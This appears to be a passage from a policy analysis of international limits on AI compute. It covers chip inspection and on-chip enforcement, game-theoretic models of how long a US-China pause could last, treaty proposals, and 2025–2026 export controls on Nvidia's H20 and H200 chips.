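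Inspectors could detect undeclared work by checking relatively few chips. If 3% of a site's chips did undeclared work, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If only 1% did, the chance would be 63%, which is above the 49% that the earlier example required. These figures hold only if inspectors know about every chip and nobody can forge the logs.

But anyone who reruns the training needs the parameters, which are the finished product and one of the developer's most valuable secrets. Shavit proposes rerunning it on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. A neutral body could also get around Coe and Vaynman's problem by reporting only whether a state had complied. But each government would worry that the other had infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Ansari adds that nobody has yet produced a version of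 these protocols that is both provably secure and efficient.

Secure enclaves could make it unnecessary to hand over the parameters. An enclave is a protected part of a chip that runs a program the chip's owner can't inspect or alter, then signs a statement about what it ran. Nvidia's H100 already has one, but Ansari reports that it did not work across many chips at once, which a large training run would need.

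Companies designed enclaves to protect customers who share a cloud provider's machines, and generally not to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Under a treaty, a state that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own buildings, with laboratories and years to work on them. Researchers have already broken into Intel's enclaves repeatedly, which is another reason for caution.

### Chips that enforce the rules

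Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would build the treaty's rules into the chip. In the design by James Petrie and colleagues, a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. It monitors the instructions and data that pass in and out, counts the operations, and can stop unlicensed work. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip by blowing fuses.

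This would be the closest equivalent to the X-ray sensor at the missile factory. The second processor could confirm that a run stayed under a cap without revealing the model, the data or the customer. It could also support claims that something did not happen, such as that a group of chips did no training last month, because it would account for all the operations they performed.

A government would have to trust the second processor. American companies design most of the leading chips, so Chinese officials would reasonably suspect a hidden way to spy on the chips or switch them off, and Americans would have the same worry about a Chinese design. Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source designs for the second processor so that anyone can check its logic. Inspectors would also have to cut open some finished chips to check that the factory followed the design.

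Ansari argues that tampering with such hardware should leave traces, as in nuclear inspections, but that the hardware doesn't need to be impossible to break. A well-equipped state could alter individual chips in a laboratory, but altering thousands would be implausibly expensive. Ansari considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture a more serious threat, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

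A second approach by Petrie would scatter about 10,000 small off-switches across each chip, each controlling an essential circuit. The switches would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they would sit on the chip's surface with no enclosure around them. Reusing chips' existing counters would be cheaper, but those are easier to tamper with because engineers made them for debugging.

Nobody has fabricated either of Petrie's designs and tested it against physical attack, and nobody knows how FlexHEG would affect a chip's speed. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that getting enough chips with those controls into use would take another four years. Until then, a treaty would have to rely on inspectors and records for the millions of chips already in service.

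### Could states keep training separate from military computing?

Supporters of a limit on compute can reply that AI should be easier to inspect than earlier military technologies because a training cluster doesn't have to share a building with anything secret. A government could put the chips a treaty covers in dedicated civilian data centres, open those to inspectors and keep its military computers elsewhere.

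This fits Coe and Vaynman's account of when inspections are safe. They compare a ban on making fissile material with a ban on building it into weapons. Making the material requires a few large, slow plants that hold few other secrets, while final assembly could happen quickly at any of many military bases. A very large training run looks more like making the material. Inspections also reveal less in a country where private firms own the sites and the press already reports on them, so the United States would find them easier to accept than China would.

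The objection is that data centres and their chips serve both civilian and military users. In 2022 the US Defense Department awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. The companies fulfil these contracts partly with the same kinds of equipment they use for other customers. A state could give military work its own buildings, at some cost, but it could still move civilian chips to military work in a crisis.

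Governments faced the same problem with aircraft after the First World War. Airliner factories could quickly switch to bombers, so the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft. Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on making any motor vehicles, including civilian ones, would have been easier to check than limits on armoured forces, but that governments could not have agreed to it if the vehicles were worth too much to the civilian economy. A ban on all large clusters would also be easier to check, but could fail for the same reason.

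With separation, a side could also cheat at its military sites if inspectors can't enter them. Suppose China exempted 5% of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to it. If those 56,000 chips matched H100s and could work together, they would perform 10^25 operations in about five days, so even a small exemption would defeat a cap on training runs at that level.

Even with such an exemption, inspectors could check a cap on the total number of chips. They could count chips entering a military site without going inside, much as the sensor at the missile factory checked what came out. But the count would reveal how much computing power the armed forces had. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they might disclose stocks of war material that had fallen to a "dangerously low level". A government with less military compute than its rivals believe could object for the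 same reason.

Keeping military work elsewhere would not protect a developer's training methods, which are also a source of power. In the earlier example of two frozen stocks of chips, a state whose methods lagged by a year raised its odds from 0.125 to 0.3 by catching up. Inspectors who brought home the leader's methods could produce the same rise, which is more than twice what the monitoring example allowed before the deal broke down. Governments would therefore have good reason to admit inspectors who count chips and measure electricity use long before they let anyone repeat a training run.

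## How long could a limit on compute or training last?

A warning from inspectors that a rival is cheating helps a government only if it still has time to act. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran designed its limits around this response time. *AI Breakout Time*, an online essay, proposes the same design for a pause in AI development. The pause would start far enough below dangerous capabilities that other states could catch a violator well before it developed them.

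Iran's deal also capped the number of centrifuges a cheater could start with. A pause on training alone sets no such cap on chips, so both states can keep installing them while they wait. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how quickly the response window then shrinks. Gan chose the model's numbers for illustration, so the dates below are not forecasts.

### The leader, the follower and the gap between them

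Gan scores AI capability from 0 to 1. At 0, AI systems can do the engineering work of machine learning by themselves. At 1, they surpass human scientists in every field. The leading country's capability, F, grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^½

K is the country's stock of compute, and x is the share of it used to make AI more capable. φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1 because better AI systems help to build their successors. Compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because of the exponent of one half. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from F = 0 to F = 1, and about 15 of those months are spent on the first half of the scale.

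The follower's capability, F_B, grows at the rate

dF_B/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research, which starts at a speed set by a and grows with its research capacity at the rate γ. The rest is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap, and it stops once the follower catches up.

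Two of the inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI. It judges that the follower is six months behind and would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. When the equation is fitted to those figures, δ is 10.6% a month and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. The follower's own research is only as fast as it would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute.

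Catching up takes twice as long as one would expect from the lead because diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the follower has to cover the last stretch through its own slow research. If that research ran at a constant speed a, closing a gap G would take ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

In a mutual pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable, so the gap between them stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. After 24 months, each has 16 times as much compute as at the start and four times the research capacity. If the follower secretly resumed work at that point, it would catch up with the still-paused leader in 5.74 months instead of 12. The catch-up time falls less than fourfold because diffusion doesn't speed up with compute.

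In Powell's models, the declining state can see its position getting worse, but here an observer who compared the two countries' best AI systems would see no change.

### What it costs to deter a breakout

Gan models this shrinking window as a game between the two governments. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of findings inspectors would make per month if one side were cheating. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each loses 27 × m from its payoff and then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. A government that learns in time that its rival is advancing can restart its own programme.

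The payoffs come from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth 4, which they expect to share equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI systems, is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Pausing together is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. Racing is worth 1.0, and a breakout that the other country doesn't answer is worth 3.2. A country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6, less than the 1.0 it would get by racing, so its threat to restart is credible.

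Suppose a cheater needs w months to catch up. Inspectors find it within that time with probability 1 − e^(−mw), and it then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0))/w = 0.383/w

This is the deterrence bound. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing and won't spend more than that on monitoring, so the participation bound is that m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both bounds can be met only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

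| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window drops below 6.89 months in month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the two governments would rather race than pay for the inspections. The date moves up to month 10.9 if either a response takes two months to organise or compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

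The agreement lasts longer if the two countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it. This makes pausing less risky, so each government has more to lose by cheating and will pay more for monitoring. In Gan's example, this extends cooperation to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, when the follower no longer has time to overtake the leader before the planned 36-month pause ends and the leader restarts. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

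At the lowest level of monitoring that deters breakouts in this model, inspectors would catch only 32% of them in time, and the other 68% would succeed. A government complies only because breaking out has no higher expected payoff than keeping to the pause. Few defence ministries would accept that level of monitoring. Holding a cheater's chance of success to 10% at the start would take 0.19 findings per month and reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains by cooperating.

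### Capping training or capping chips

The window shrinks because the follower's research capacity grows during the pause. With no growth, a breakout begun in the third year would take as long as one begun on the first day. The table below applies the same equations and starting values to other growth rates. Only the top row is Gan's own case, and the last column assumes the pause lasts at least until the date shown.

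| What grows while training stops | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Catch-up time after 24 months | Month in which monitoring costs too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, doubling every 6 months | 12 | 5.7 | 19 |
| Efficiency of methods only, tripling every year | 12.5 | 7 | 25 |
| Chips, doubling every 12 months | 13 | 9 | 42 |
| Nothing | 15 | 15 | Never |

Halving the growth rate of chips more than doubles the life of the agreement. A complete freeze on chips helps less than one might expect if methods keep improving. The ability to break out therefore builds up under a limit on training that lets chip stocks grow and, somewhat more slowly, under a limit on chips that lets research continue.

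A cap that covers only training also favours the state with more chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports on FlexHEG chips, note that this state could use its chips to run AI research assistants, which would speed up its search for better methods.

According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), caps on total operations or hardware are unlikely to slow algorithmic innovation dramatically. If past trends continue to 2028, caps of around 1,000 H100s or 10^24 operations might begin to have an effect. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research as well as limit training, according to its *Summary* (2026).

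*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives compute more weight. It assumes that better methods come from experiments, which need compute. Under this assumption, if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of task that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. In an illustrative forecast, slower growth in OpenAI's compute delays systems that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. Both dates are probably too late, because the forecast started from task lengths that doubled every seven months. METR, which measures these lengths, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

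A cap on chips also reduces income more than a cap on training does, which is why some people would rather let compute grow. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, argues that this growth is good as long as the deal holds. The author wants measures set up in advance to make compute easier to limit if the deal breaks down, which the author considers a bigger risk than a covert project. Under Plan A, as *What Plan A Cannot Verify* describes it, each side's newest computers would be where the other could destroy them. That threat could replace a cap on chips, but only if each government believed the other would carry it out.

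### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and how long an agreement lasts depends heavily on them. If the leader expects 55% of control in a race instead of 50%, the follower gains less from pausing, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. At 60%, it lasts until month 2.9.

The agreement needs governments that think a race is dangerous enough to be worth pausing, but not so dangerous that they would never run one. The model assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in a race, but simulating a race in the same model gives 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. At 28%, the governments gain so little from pausing that they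 stop paying for monitoring almost at once.

The leader can cheat too, and Gan simply assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond. If the leader's breakout also gets faster as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the follower loses its protection first, and the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

The follower in the main example is also much weaker than China appears to be. Epoch AI's chip counts imply an American advantage of roughly fourteen to one. In Gan's equations, a follower with one fourteenth of the leader's compute does research at about 0.27 of the leader's speed, instead of 0.13. If it still starts six months behind, it catches up in 9.1 months, and the agreement lasts only to month 8. The chip counts are rough, and Chinese companies rent some chips abroad, but the true window is probably shorter, not longer.

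A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement could start at the baseline cost. At half that cost, one could start but would last only about five months by the same equations. If the countries were also equal in capability, an agreement would be possible only if a breakout had to open a lead of at least 6.89 months to be decisive.

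The main example also counts the frozen leader as having lost the contest once the follower passes it. In the simulation, though, the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, because it does research much faster once it restarts. A breakout is therefore worth attempting only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example to launch a cyberattack. If only being first to the top matters, the main threat comes from the leader.

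Gan's game counts only the money spent on monitoring. It leaves out what inspectors learn, which Coe and Vaynman argue is the real drawback. If the loss of secrets adds a quarter to the cost of each unit of monitoring, the last workable date falls to about month 12. If it adds three quarters, no agreement can start. These figures assume that the harm from lost secrets rises smoothly with the amount of monitoring. That assumption favors agreement, since one visit to the wrong building could harm a government more than years of counting chips.

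### How much does the first defector gain?

Aarne and Petrie approach stability from the other end. They ask how likely a cheater would have to be to win the race that follows, and they set the value of keeping the agreement at 1. Winning is worth U, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability r, and the first state to defect otherwise wins with probability p, the agreement is stable when

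U × (1 − r) × p < 1

With U = 1.5 and r = 0.1, a state would defect only if it expected to win at least 74% of the time. The result depends heavily on U. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough, though raising the risk of catastrophe to a third brings the threshold back up to about 75%. When r is above 1 − 1/U, no head start makes cheating worthwhile. (The appendix misprints this condition as 1/U.)

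Losing to a rival is surely better than extinction, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If losing is worth 0.2, the threshold in the first case falls from 74% to 70%. With Gan's payoffs, the threshold is 68%, so the two models agree fairly closely, but both thresholds depend on payoffs that the modelers chose.

The argument favours inspection over chips that enforce the rules themselves. Under inspection, if one side is caught cheating, the other can abandon the limits immediately, which keeps the cheater's chance of winning close to one half. If the chips enforced the limits, a state that had secretly learned to disable the locks would face a rival whose chips were still locked. The drawback of inspection is that both sides hold a great deal of unrestricted compute, so a collapse of the agreement could start a very fast race.

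The cheater's chance of winning also rises as the agreement ages if chip stocks keep growing. An inspection system that takes four months to find a breach uses up a third of a 12-month window at the start, but more than two thirds of the shorter window two years later.

Signing an agreement is harder than staying in it, because the leading state has more to gain from a race. A leader that expects to win 80% of the time would get 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it would refuse an agreement worth 1. It would sign if its rival offered a concession worth a little over 0.08, or if it came to believe that a race carries a risk above one in six.

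### Agreements with an end date

A temporary freeze requires less compensation than a permanent one. In the oilfield example with an endless horizon and a discount factor of 0.9, the rising state loses 3.6 from a permanent freeze but 1.5 from one that postpones the build-up by five periods. The state seeking the freeze can offer 0.7 at once, which is enough to compensate for a freeze of two periods.

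The other 2.1 still gives the rising state a reason not to settle, and that reason grows stronger as the limit nears its end. With one period left, waiting is worth 3.2 more to the rising state than a permanent settlement at today's odds. The next extension will therefore require a larger concession than the first, unless something has changed by then.

If war would do little enough damage, the threat of preventive war also returns. In the last period before the freeze ends, the declining state again faces a single permanent jump in its rival's odds of winning a war, and Fearon's condition for war holds as it did without a freeze. Both sides would then prefer to renew the freeze, but the rising state could demand better terms if it doubted that its rival would attack. Lifting a cap in small steps avoids the jump.

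Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies how such a limit should end. Eight sets of arms control and environmental treaties offer little guidance, because none specifies the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled. They mostly set out how a state may leave. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, had a ten-year term with one possible extension of up to five years. The two countries extended it in 2021, days before the deadline. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired.

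Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute. Meanwhile, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A fixed date is easy to verify, but reaching it doesn't mean development has become safe. Developers who expected no renewal would spend the last months preparing to scale up.

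A state could withdraw from the agreement on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement suddenly obtaining enough chips to match the members. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, so members need to be free to respond within that time.

If chips kept accumulating at Gan's rate, compute would grow about a thousandfold in five years, and the follower's catch-up time would fall to about one month. The catch-up time would be shorter than the four-month notice period before the end of the third year. A state that trained in secret during the notice period could then catch up before its rival was formally free to restart. Finke's proposal therefore seems to need a limit on chips as well, or a duty to open more sites to inspectors as soon as a state gives notice.

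A near end date discourages cheating, because a breakout is worthwhile only if it succeeds before the other side restarts on schedule. In Gan's main example, a pause of about 25 months would pass the test throughout. Monitoring would deter a breakout until month 18.9, and after that too little time would remain for one to succeed. Renewing the pause would be difficult, because the two governments would have to find cheaper monitoring or larger gains from cooperation.

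Compute that builds up during a pause also affects what happens afterwards. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the danger of holding a powerful system for longer with the danger avoided by moving through later stages faster. A pause that yields no new knowledge about safety lowers total risk if it starts before month 12.8 of the transition, and raises it if it starts later. This result assumes that the danger of each new step grows only in proportion to speed. If it grows faster, a rush at the end of an agreement could undo much of the benefit.

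The effect of a failed renewal depends on the design of the limit. When a treaty lapses, everyone is free to race. Under one design that Aarne and Petrie describe, each version of the rules in a FlexHEG chip would expire after, say, three months, and the chip would lock until the participating governments signed a new version. All sides would have a reason to renew, because a failure to agree would stop everyone's work. But each government could also blackmail the others, and one that had secretly unlocked its own chips could shut down its rivals' chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority extend the old rules.

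MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt that could last for decades if necessary. In Gan's equations, no pause could last that long while research capacity kept growing, whatever the cost of monitoring, because the catch-up time eventually falls towards zero.

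## Would the United States and China bargain over compute?

Researchers have written detailed plans for limiting compute, but no government has adopted one. The United States and China have bargained over AI chips, mainly about who may buy them and at what price. By November 2026 they were also talking about AI safety, but nothing they had announced would limit either side's chips, data centres or training runs.

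### What researchers have proposed

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would ban the training of any AI system above an agreed amount of compute, anywhere in the world. Under MIRI's similar 2025 draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training runs to 10^24 operations and restricts some research. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would pause AI development but let both states keep building data centres. Each would keep its newest computers where the other could destroy them.

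Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead proposes limits on the chip trade. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Governments would begin with a registry of chips, then add random audits, and later build controls into the chips themselves. A state that accepted the oversight could go on training larger systems.

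| Plan | What it would limit | Who would bear the cost | What a state that expects to gain by waiting would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | Training runs above an agreed size | Every state that could train larger systems | Safety from other states' most dangerous systems |
| Belfield (2024) | Chip imports by states without certified regulation | Exporters that lose sales, and importers that must accept oversight | Access to advanced chips |
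| MIRI (2025) | Training runs and some research | Every state that could build stronger AI | Safety from a rival's breakthrough, and continued use of today's AI |
| Plan A (2026) | AI development, while chip stocks grow | Both states, which expose their newest computers to attack | More data centres, so it can resume from a stronger position |

MIRI's plan and the 2023 treaty depend mainly on governments fearing advanced AI enough to stop for their own sakes. Belfield's agreement would give a rising state that joined more chips, which it would want whether or not it was afraid. But chips are a source of power, and the agreement would not stop that state from overtaking its rivals. This fits Belfield's aim of making sure nobody carries out a dangerous training run unseen, though it would do little to reassure a declining state that worries about its rival's growth.

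Chips have one advantage as a concession made in instalments. They go out of date within a few years, so the recipient needs a continuing supply, which the seller can stop if the recipient cheats. But unlike the fuel oil that the United States sent to North Korea in the 1990s, chips make the recipient stronger in the meantime.

The reward also loses its value if the recipient can make its own chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. China is the state most determined to escape dependence on those few companies. He seems to expect China to join late, since "agreements with adversaries" are the last step he lists for a joint AI project between the United States and its allies. He also accepts that his plans would be much less attractive if developers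 found large gains in efficiency or learned to spread training across many sites.

### Getting by without an agreement

Since 2022 the United States has relied mostly on denying chips to China through export controls, which need neither Beijing's consent nor inspectors in Chinese data centres. China has about one in eighteen of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, which is consistent with the controls having worked.

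In the models, denial delays a power shift but does not prevent it. Suppose controls hold the rising state's odds of winning a war at 0.3 for one more period, after which its own factories raise them to 0.7. Over three periods, the state gets 1.3 by waiting and 0.9 from a permanent settlement at today's odds. Waiting still gains it 0.4, but the gain comes one period later. If the state values each period at 0.8 of the one before, the delay cuts the gain's present value from 0.32 to 0.26.

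Denying China compute also invites retaliation. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Monteiro and Debs suggest that a state may prefer war to an inefficient peace if a rival holds down its growth.

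Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter each other by threatening sabotage, ranging from covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical strikes on data centres. This needs no treaty either, and it restrains both sides. Whether the threat deters depends on how reliable the sabotage is.

In the two-period example, the declining state loses 0.4 if the power shift goes ahead. Suppose sabotage costs it 0.1, including the risk of retaliation, and keeps the rising state's odds at 0.3 if it works. The declining state will then attempt sabotage if the chance of success is above 25%. The rising state, whose build-up costs 0.1, holds back only if that chance is above 75%. Between 25% and 75%, the threat is credible but doesn't deter, so the rising state builds, its rival attacks the data centres, and both bear the costs.

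Burying or guarding data centres could therefore make sabotage more common, by lowering its chance of success from above 75% to below that. Plan A would have the opposite effect by leaving the newest computers exposed. If the attacker would lose more than 0.4 from retaliation, the threat of sabotage is not credible however reliable the sabotage is, and that may well be the case between nuclear powers.

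A state could also hold back on its own, an option that *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines. In the example, a rising state does better to hold back if building up would provoke a war (0.6 against 0.5) or sabotage that is more than 75% reliable. If it expects neither, holding back would give up 0.4 for nothing in return.

A short pause might hurt the leading state less than it seems. Gan's follower needs nine months to a year to catch a leader that has stopped, so the United States could stop for several months, see whether China did the same, and still be ahead. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has stopped training, so China might not believe that the United States had paused.

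### Selling the H20 and the H200

The clearest recent case of states trading a source of AI power is the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. Nvidia had weakened its H20 chip to comply with earlier export rules. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to sell H20s to China (Nvidia 2025). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it sold $4.6 billion of H20s.

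The US government began issuing licences in July. In August it announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia told investors that a few of its Chinese customers had licences, but it recorded no H20 revenue from China that quarter (Fortune, 2025).

The 15% never had a clear legal basis. The government had stated an "expectation" of payment but had not published a rule, and Nvidia warned that any such request could lead to lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still presented the arrangement as a model for other companies, according to a second report by Fortune (2025).

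On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, and AMD its equivalent, in exchange for a 25% fee, as a legal note on JD Supra recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule on 15 January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse such sales. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it agreed to consider each application if the exporter met several conditions:

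- The exports must not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau must be no more than half of what American customers have received of the same chip.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that barred users can't reach the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips before they leave.

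The limit of one half looks a little like the three-to-five ratio that Japan accepted in 1922. BIS said its conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. But Japan agreed to its ratio in exchange for a freeze on Pacific fortifications, while Beijing has made no such agreement. The limit binds American exporters, one product at a time, and does not count China's own chips or the newer ones that only Americans can buy. Washington can also change it at any time.

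The United States asked for money rather than restraint in return for the H200 sales. Trump said the policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In the models, a declining state pays its rival to stay weaker, but the United States, which has tried to hold China back, was selling it chips that would make it stronger.

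### How many chips changed hands

The volumes were much smaller than the approvals. By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the transfer of 879,868 H200s and equivalent AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million or more that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released these figures in November, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Defense Department has linked to the Chinese military.

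If Chinese companies had received all of these chips, and Epoch AI had not already counted any of them, China's stock would have risen from 1.12 million to about 2 million. The American advantage would have shrunk from about 14 to 1 to about 8 to 1. In Gan's equations, where research speed depends on the square root of compute, Chinese developers would have done their own research about a third faster. That is a large power shift for a government to be able to bring about by signing 21 licences.

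Most of the chips do not seem to have reached China. In May Beijing had still not formally approved imports, although BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies (MLex, *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay*, 2026). The first H200s arrived in the summer and made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter (The Next Web, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026). In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation. A 25% charge on all of those sales would bring the US government about $600 million.

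Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because sales of under $3.3 billion over the two quarters would mean a price below $5,500 a chip, a fraction of what an H200 normally costs. Either the count is too high or Nvidia had not yet booked most of those chips as sales.

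Beijing restricted the imports to encourage its companies to use Chinese processors, as a patient rising state would. Suppose imported chips would raise China's odds by 0.05 now, while a protected chip industry would raise them by 0.10 in the next period. China would then do better to refuse the imports if it valued the next period more than half as much as this one. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had used a similar argument to lobby for the sales, saying that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors.

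If both are right about the effect on China's chip industry, selling older chips could speed up China's rise at first but slow it in the long run. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Beijing's refusal is some evidence that its officials think the long-run effect matters more, though they may also worry about relying on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

### Closing the rental route

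Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. In mid-November 2026, the US government moved to stop this after press reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose chips Chinese firms used remotely. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the official measure of a chip's speed. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

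That threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take a little under six weeks to perform 10^24 operations, the most MIRI's draft would allow in one training run, and more than a year to perform 10^25. Data centres that share a workload count together, so a company couldn't simply spread one run across several sites. Washington's limit on rented compute is therefore about as strict as the strictest treaty proposal, but it applies only to Chinese companies and a few others.

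The rule also exposed a quarrel inside the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which is unusual for an agency describing its own rule. International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* describes Bessent's earlier complaint that the Commerce Department was slow to act against suspected Chinese front companies. The bargaining models treat each state as a single player, but a Chinese negotiator would have to guess which department would end up applying a deal.

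On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and gave no reason. Three days later Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that he didn't expect the policy to change. So Washington, Nvidia and Beijing all have to agree before an H200 can reach a Chinese data centre, and by late November only Washington was clearly willing.

### Where the talks stand

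China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their regular trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The two leaders also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

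In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He said they had agreed to set up the alert channel, but added that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The new rule on rented chips came five days later, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Beijing's account of the meeting, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reported that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it did not mention chips.

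The alert channel was less settled than Bessent had suggested. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two governments had agreed only "in principle" to explore one, and that its scope was unclear. Trump told reporters that he and Xi both thought minimal safeguards were a good thing. Asked what that meant, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to the Czech site iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

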